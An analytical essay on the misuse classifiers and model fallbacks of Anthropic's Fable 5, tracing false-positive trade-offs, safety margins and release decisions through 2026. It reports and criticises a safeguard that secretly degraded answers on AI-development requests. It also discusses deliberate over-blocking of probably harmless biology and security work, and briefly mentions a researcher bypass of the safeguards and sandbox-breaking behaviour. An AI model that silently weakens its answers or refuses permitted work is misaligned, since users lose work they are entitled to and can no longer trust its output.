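Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use, but with more safeguards against misuse. Classifiers, which are smaller AI models, check conversations for requests that could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. They also look for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers it and the user sees a notice. A false positive therefore gives the user a weaker model, whereas after a blocked command in Claude Code the same model carries on with the task.

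### What a fallback costs and prevents

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it called an answer from Opus 4.8 "a far better experience than an outright refusal." When the intervention is a switch to Opus 4.8, C in the break-even rule is the difference in value between the two models' answers. That difference may be zero for a question about a sore throat, but it may decide whether a week of research succeeds.

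The share of harm prevented, r, depends on the same gap between the models. A fallback prevents only the harm that the stronger model could help cause and the weaker one could not. If the weaker model or a textbook would give the same answer, r is close to zero, and even an enormous possible loss can't justify the switch.

The ideal fallback is therefore nearly as good as the main model at everything except the dangerous skill. By August, the newer Opus 5 had become the fallback for biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes it as a capable model without Fable 5's level of biological ability. If that is right, the change should have reduced C by more than it reduced r.

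Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 have similar safeguards, which Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains. After a switch, the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. If the user does, the original request may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also check files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. Users can turn off automatic switching, but a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

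At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions. The blogger cozypet, in *What Anthropic Didn't Say About Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, points out that a session can be a single question or hours of automated work. If 5% of ten-request sessions include a fallback and every request has the same independent risk, about 0.5% of requests trigger a fallback, and a run of 500 requests has a 92% chance of at least one. In practice, the risk depends mostly on the topic, so a long run on network security might trigger the classifier repeatedly, while one on accounting software might never trigger it.

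### The safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to flag some requests that are probably harmless, a band it calls the safety margin. In effect, Anthropic lowers the intervention threshold so that only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

In a later post, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use" work, such as penetration testing, in which a company hires someone to attack its own systems. The other two categories are "low-risk dual use", which includes scanning publicly accessible systems, and "benign use", which includes debugging. The margin covers a large part of the low-risk category and some benign requests.

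Based on these categories, Anthropic counts a flagged request as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to flag it, regardless of whether the request would have led to harm. If a hospital's security tester asks for help with an authorised penetration test and gets a fallback, Anthropic counts the fallback as correct. Its false-positive figures therefore leave out many harmless requests from professionals.

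In biology, the company went further and launched Fable 5 with almost all queries blocked because, it said, misuse could be catastrophic. Its tests indicated that the model could give a malicious user significant help not available elsewhere, and US intelligence agencies consider it likely that several states have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked multiple accounts whose activity could have supported the development of biological weapons (McPhillips, 2026, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*). The base rate is therefore probably above zero, but estimating it would also require the number of users.

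Whether the low threshold is worthwhile depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million harmless biology requests fall back to the weaker model while Anthropic improves the classifier, and that each fallback costs the user a dollar's worth of quality, or $100 million in total. If an attack would do $10 billion of damage, the low threshold is worth its cost if it reduces the chance of an attack by at least one percentage point. If an attack would do $1 trillion of damage, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points is enough. But a dollar per fallback may be far too low. Anthropic sees biology and medicine as AI's greatest opportunity to do good, and if fallbacks delay a treatment by months, some patients who needed it may die.

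Anthropic also argues that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Biologists would have used Opus 4.8 during that time anyway, and so would everyone else. Compared with a delay, the wide margin therefore took little from biologists and gave other users a better model. The argument is weaker if Anthropic could have built a more precise classifier before June, which outsiders can't judge.

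### From June to November

| Date in 2026 | Change | Reported effect on users | Reported evidence about misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch | Most biology blocked; fallbacks in under 5% of sessions | No harmful single-message request succeeded in one external cybersecurity test |
| 1 July | New cybersecurity classifier | More flags in routine coding and debugging | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
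| 7 August | Retrained biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | No rate |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Fewer false positives than Fable 5 at launch | Top score in an internal cybersecurity test |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early tests | Company describes it as equally robust |

The July change followed a dispute with the US government. The government put export controls on Fable 5 on 12 June, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. The new classifier blocked the behaviour the researchers had reported, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests.

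Anthropic says that weaker public models could find the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 found for the researchers. If so, r was close to zero for those requests, and the additional false positives added little protection against attackers. But the new classifier probably helped end a 19-day suspension of the model for all users. Anthropic also has an interest in describing the bypass as minor, although it says that government testers considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

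The July change looks mainly like a move along the ROC curve to a lower threshold for code, since the classifier caught more but also raised more false positives. The August change is harder to classify because Anthropic both rewrote the rules for what the biology classifier should flag and retrained it. Anthropic says the classifier got better at telling benign questions from dual-use ones, but also says that the company moved the boundary to let more benign requests through. Some of the 85% reduction may therefore come from better detection and some from a higher threshold. Anthropic says only that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research.

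The reduction in fallbacks could come from a better classifier or from a higher threshold on the old one, and its size alone doesn't show which. Suppose a million biology requests include 100 harmful ones, and the launch classifier flags 900,000 requests, including 99 of the harmful ones. An 85% reduction leaves 135,000 flags. A better classifier might still catch 99 harmful requests, while the old one with a higher threshold might catch only 80. Users would notice the same improvement either way, but with the higher threshold, misses would rise from one to 20.

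For Fable 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports a wider margin in cybersecurity and fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. On a single ROC curve, lowering the threshold can't reduce false positives, so if the margin is wider than Fable 5's, the classifier must have improved or its task must have changed. But the card also compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5, so "wider" may mean wider than Opus 5's margin. The task did change in one way, because Anthropic now lets Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code, which it considers more useful to defenders than to attackers. Permitting a whole type of request reduces blocks even if the classifier is no more accurate.

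The card also comes closest to giving a miss rate. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the top score on a set of harmful cybersecurity examples. In a separate external test, an automated attacker obtained useful information for two of 200 queries, both dual-use. A perfect score on 300 examples, for instance, would still be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 1%, and attackers can write requests unlike any in the test.

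In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests and 40% fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). For the overall reduction to be 55%, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks must have concerned cybersecurity, if other categories were rare. If Fable 5.1 kept the August improvement, biology fallbacks are now at about 9% of their launch level for the same mix of requests. To be equally robust with so many fewer blocks, Fable 5.2 would need a better classifier or a narrower definition of what to block. Without miss rates for both versions, outsiders can't rule out that part of the reduction came from a higher threshold.

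### Complaints and a hidden safeguard

The wide margin drew complaints from the start. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* reported sharp criticism of the filters. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher who had joined Anthropic a month earlier, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch." The August update was meant to help people with everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and school biology. Fallbacks on such questions prevent almost no harm, because a weaker model can answer them too.

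The switch needs no cooperation from the user, so distrust doesn't reduce r the way it does with alarms. Users may instead leave for another company's model. If that model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, a malicious user who leaves escapes the protection, and Anthropic also loses honest customers.

The strongest reaction was to a safeguard that made Fable 5's answers less useful without notifying the user. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that it applied to requests about developing advanced AI, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic had disclosed the safeguard in a 319-page document and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic.

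Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called it appalling to lose access for research in this way. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic could still use its best model for AI research while hampering others. Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. Within two days of the launch, the company apologised and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8.

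Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be more robust because users can probe it to find its limits, and that making it robust takes time. According to the company, a hidden safeguard can target a narrower set of requests and cause very few false positives. A spokesperson warned that users might experience more false positives while Anthropic refined its classifiers.

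A false positive can do much more damage when the intervention is hidden. A researcher who sees a notice can rephrase the request or use another model. Without a notice, the researcher may spend days working from a weakened answer or abandon an idea that would have worked. People also can't report errors they don't know about, so Anthropic loses information it needs to improve the classifier. Hidden interventions also make the model's answers harder to rely on, because the absence of a notice no longer means that an answer is the model's best.

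These interventions also fall unevenly, which the 0.03% average doesn't show. If one request in 1,000 came from people who build large AI models, and all the affected requests were theirs, the safeguard would weaken 30% of their answers.

Some evidence suggests that the visible version did not cause unusually many false positives. By September, Anthropic listed AI development among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates, along with biology and distillation (copying a model's abilities). That is only a ranking, and it doesn't show how the rate changed after June. Willison welcomed the notices but would have preferred Anthropic to drop this category of restrictions.

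### Emotional conversations in ChatGPT

OpenAI had faced similar anger in September 2025, when it began testing a system that could switch ChatGPT to another model during sensitive or emotional conversations. Nield, in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, reports that users could not turn the system off or easily tell when it had switched models. Many were paying for access to a model they had chosen. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the model picker "basically UI theater."

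Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied in a post that the switch was temporary, that the system decided separately for each message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A false positive might therefore affect only one reply, whereas Claude's weaker model stays on until the user switches back. But ChatGPT users had to suspect a switch before they would ask, while Fable 5's biology and cybersecurity safeguards notify the user of every switch.

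Turley described the replacement as a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed to handle such conversations with extra care, so it was not necessarily weaker either. A false positive mainly meant that the user lost a model whose manner they preferred. The benefit of switching depends on whether the replacement helps people in distress, and Turley's post contains no data on that.

The two companies' systems also protect different people. A biological weapon would harm strangers, and a user can't accept that risk for them. In an emotional conversation, the person most at risk is usually the user, so an adult's wish to choose the model deserves more weight. But someone in a crisis may not be able to make that choice well, and some ChatGPT users are teenagers. Anthropic's reason for hiding a safeguard mostly doesn't apply to these conversations, since few people in distress are probing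 the system for weaknesses.

### Different thresholds for verified researchers

A virologist and a terrorist can send the same request. A classifier that checks only the text can't distinguish them at any threshold, so telling them apart requires information about who is asking. Anthropic has two verification programmes, one for life sciences and one for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for access to Mythos, which has fewer restrictions.

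The break-even rule supports this even if the break-even probability is the same for everyone, because the base rate of harm differs between groups. Suppose that one in 100,000 public requests about virus design has a harmful purpose, compared with one in 10 million from verified laboratories, and that a certain wording is 50 times as common in harmful requests as in harmless ones. The chance that a request with this wording is harmful is then about 1 in 2,000 for the public and 1 in 200,000 for the laboratories. If the break-even probability is 1 in 20,000, the public request should fall back and the laboratory's should go through, even though the classifier gives both the same score.

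A second reason for a higher threshold is that a false positive harms a laboratory more, because losing the stronger model may delay a drug project. Anthropic says it also uses "account trust signals" to reduce false positives on Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, which could give people outside the programmes some of the same benefit.

But a low base rate may not last once the group has special access, because attackers then have a reason to apply under false pretences or steal a verified account. A less restricted model could also help them do more harm. Vetting is a detector too, and it can approve an impostor or reject an honest applicant. Independent researchers may also find it harder to qualify than established institutions. Anthropic's June plan for biology access limited the possible damage by removing only the biology and chemistry safeguards and keeping the cybersecurity ones.

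### Pausing general releases

Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The pause will last until Anthropic has better systems to flag harmful use, according to *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (Crossmap News, 2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the pause came amid mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects a halt to AI development but argues for slowing down enough to manage its risks.

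In June, Anthropic chose to release Fable 5 with a wide margin instead of waiting for better classifiers. The pause is the opposite choice. For the public, it has the same effect as a classifier that sends every request for the new model to an older one. That can be worthwhile if the new model could help with serious harm in so many fields that a safe margin would cover most of what people want to use it for, or if the classifiers would miss too many harmful requests at any threshold users would tolerate. But the pause applies only to new models, so it does nothing about harmful requests that Fable 5.2's classifiers miss.
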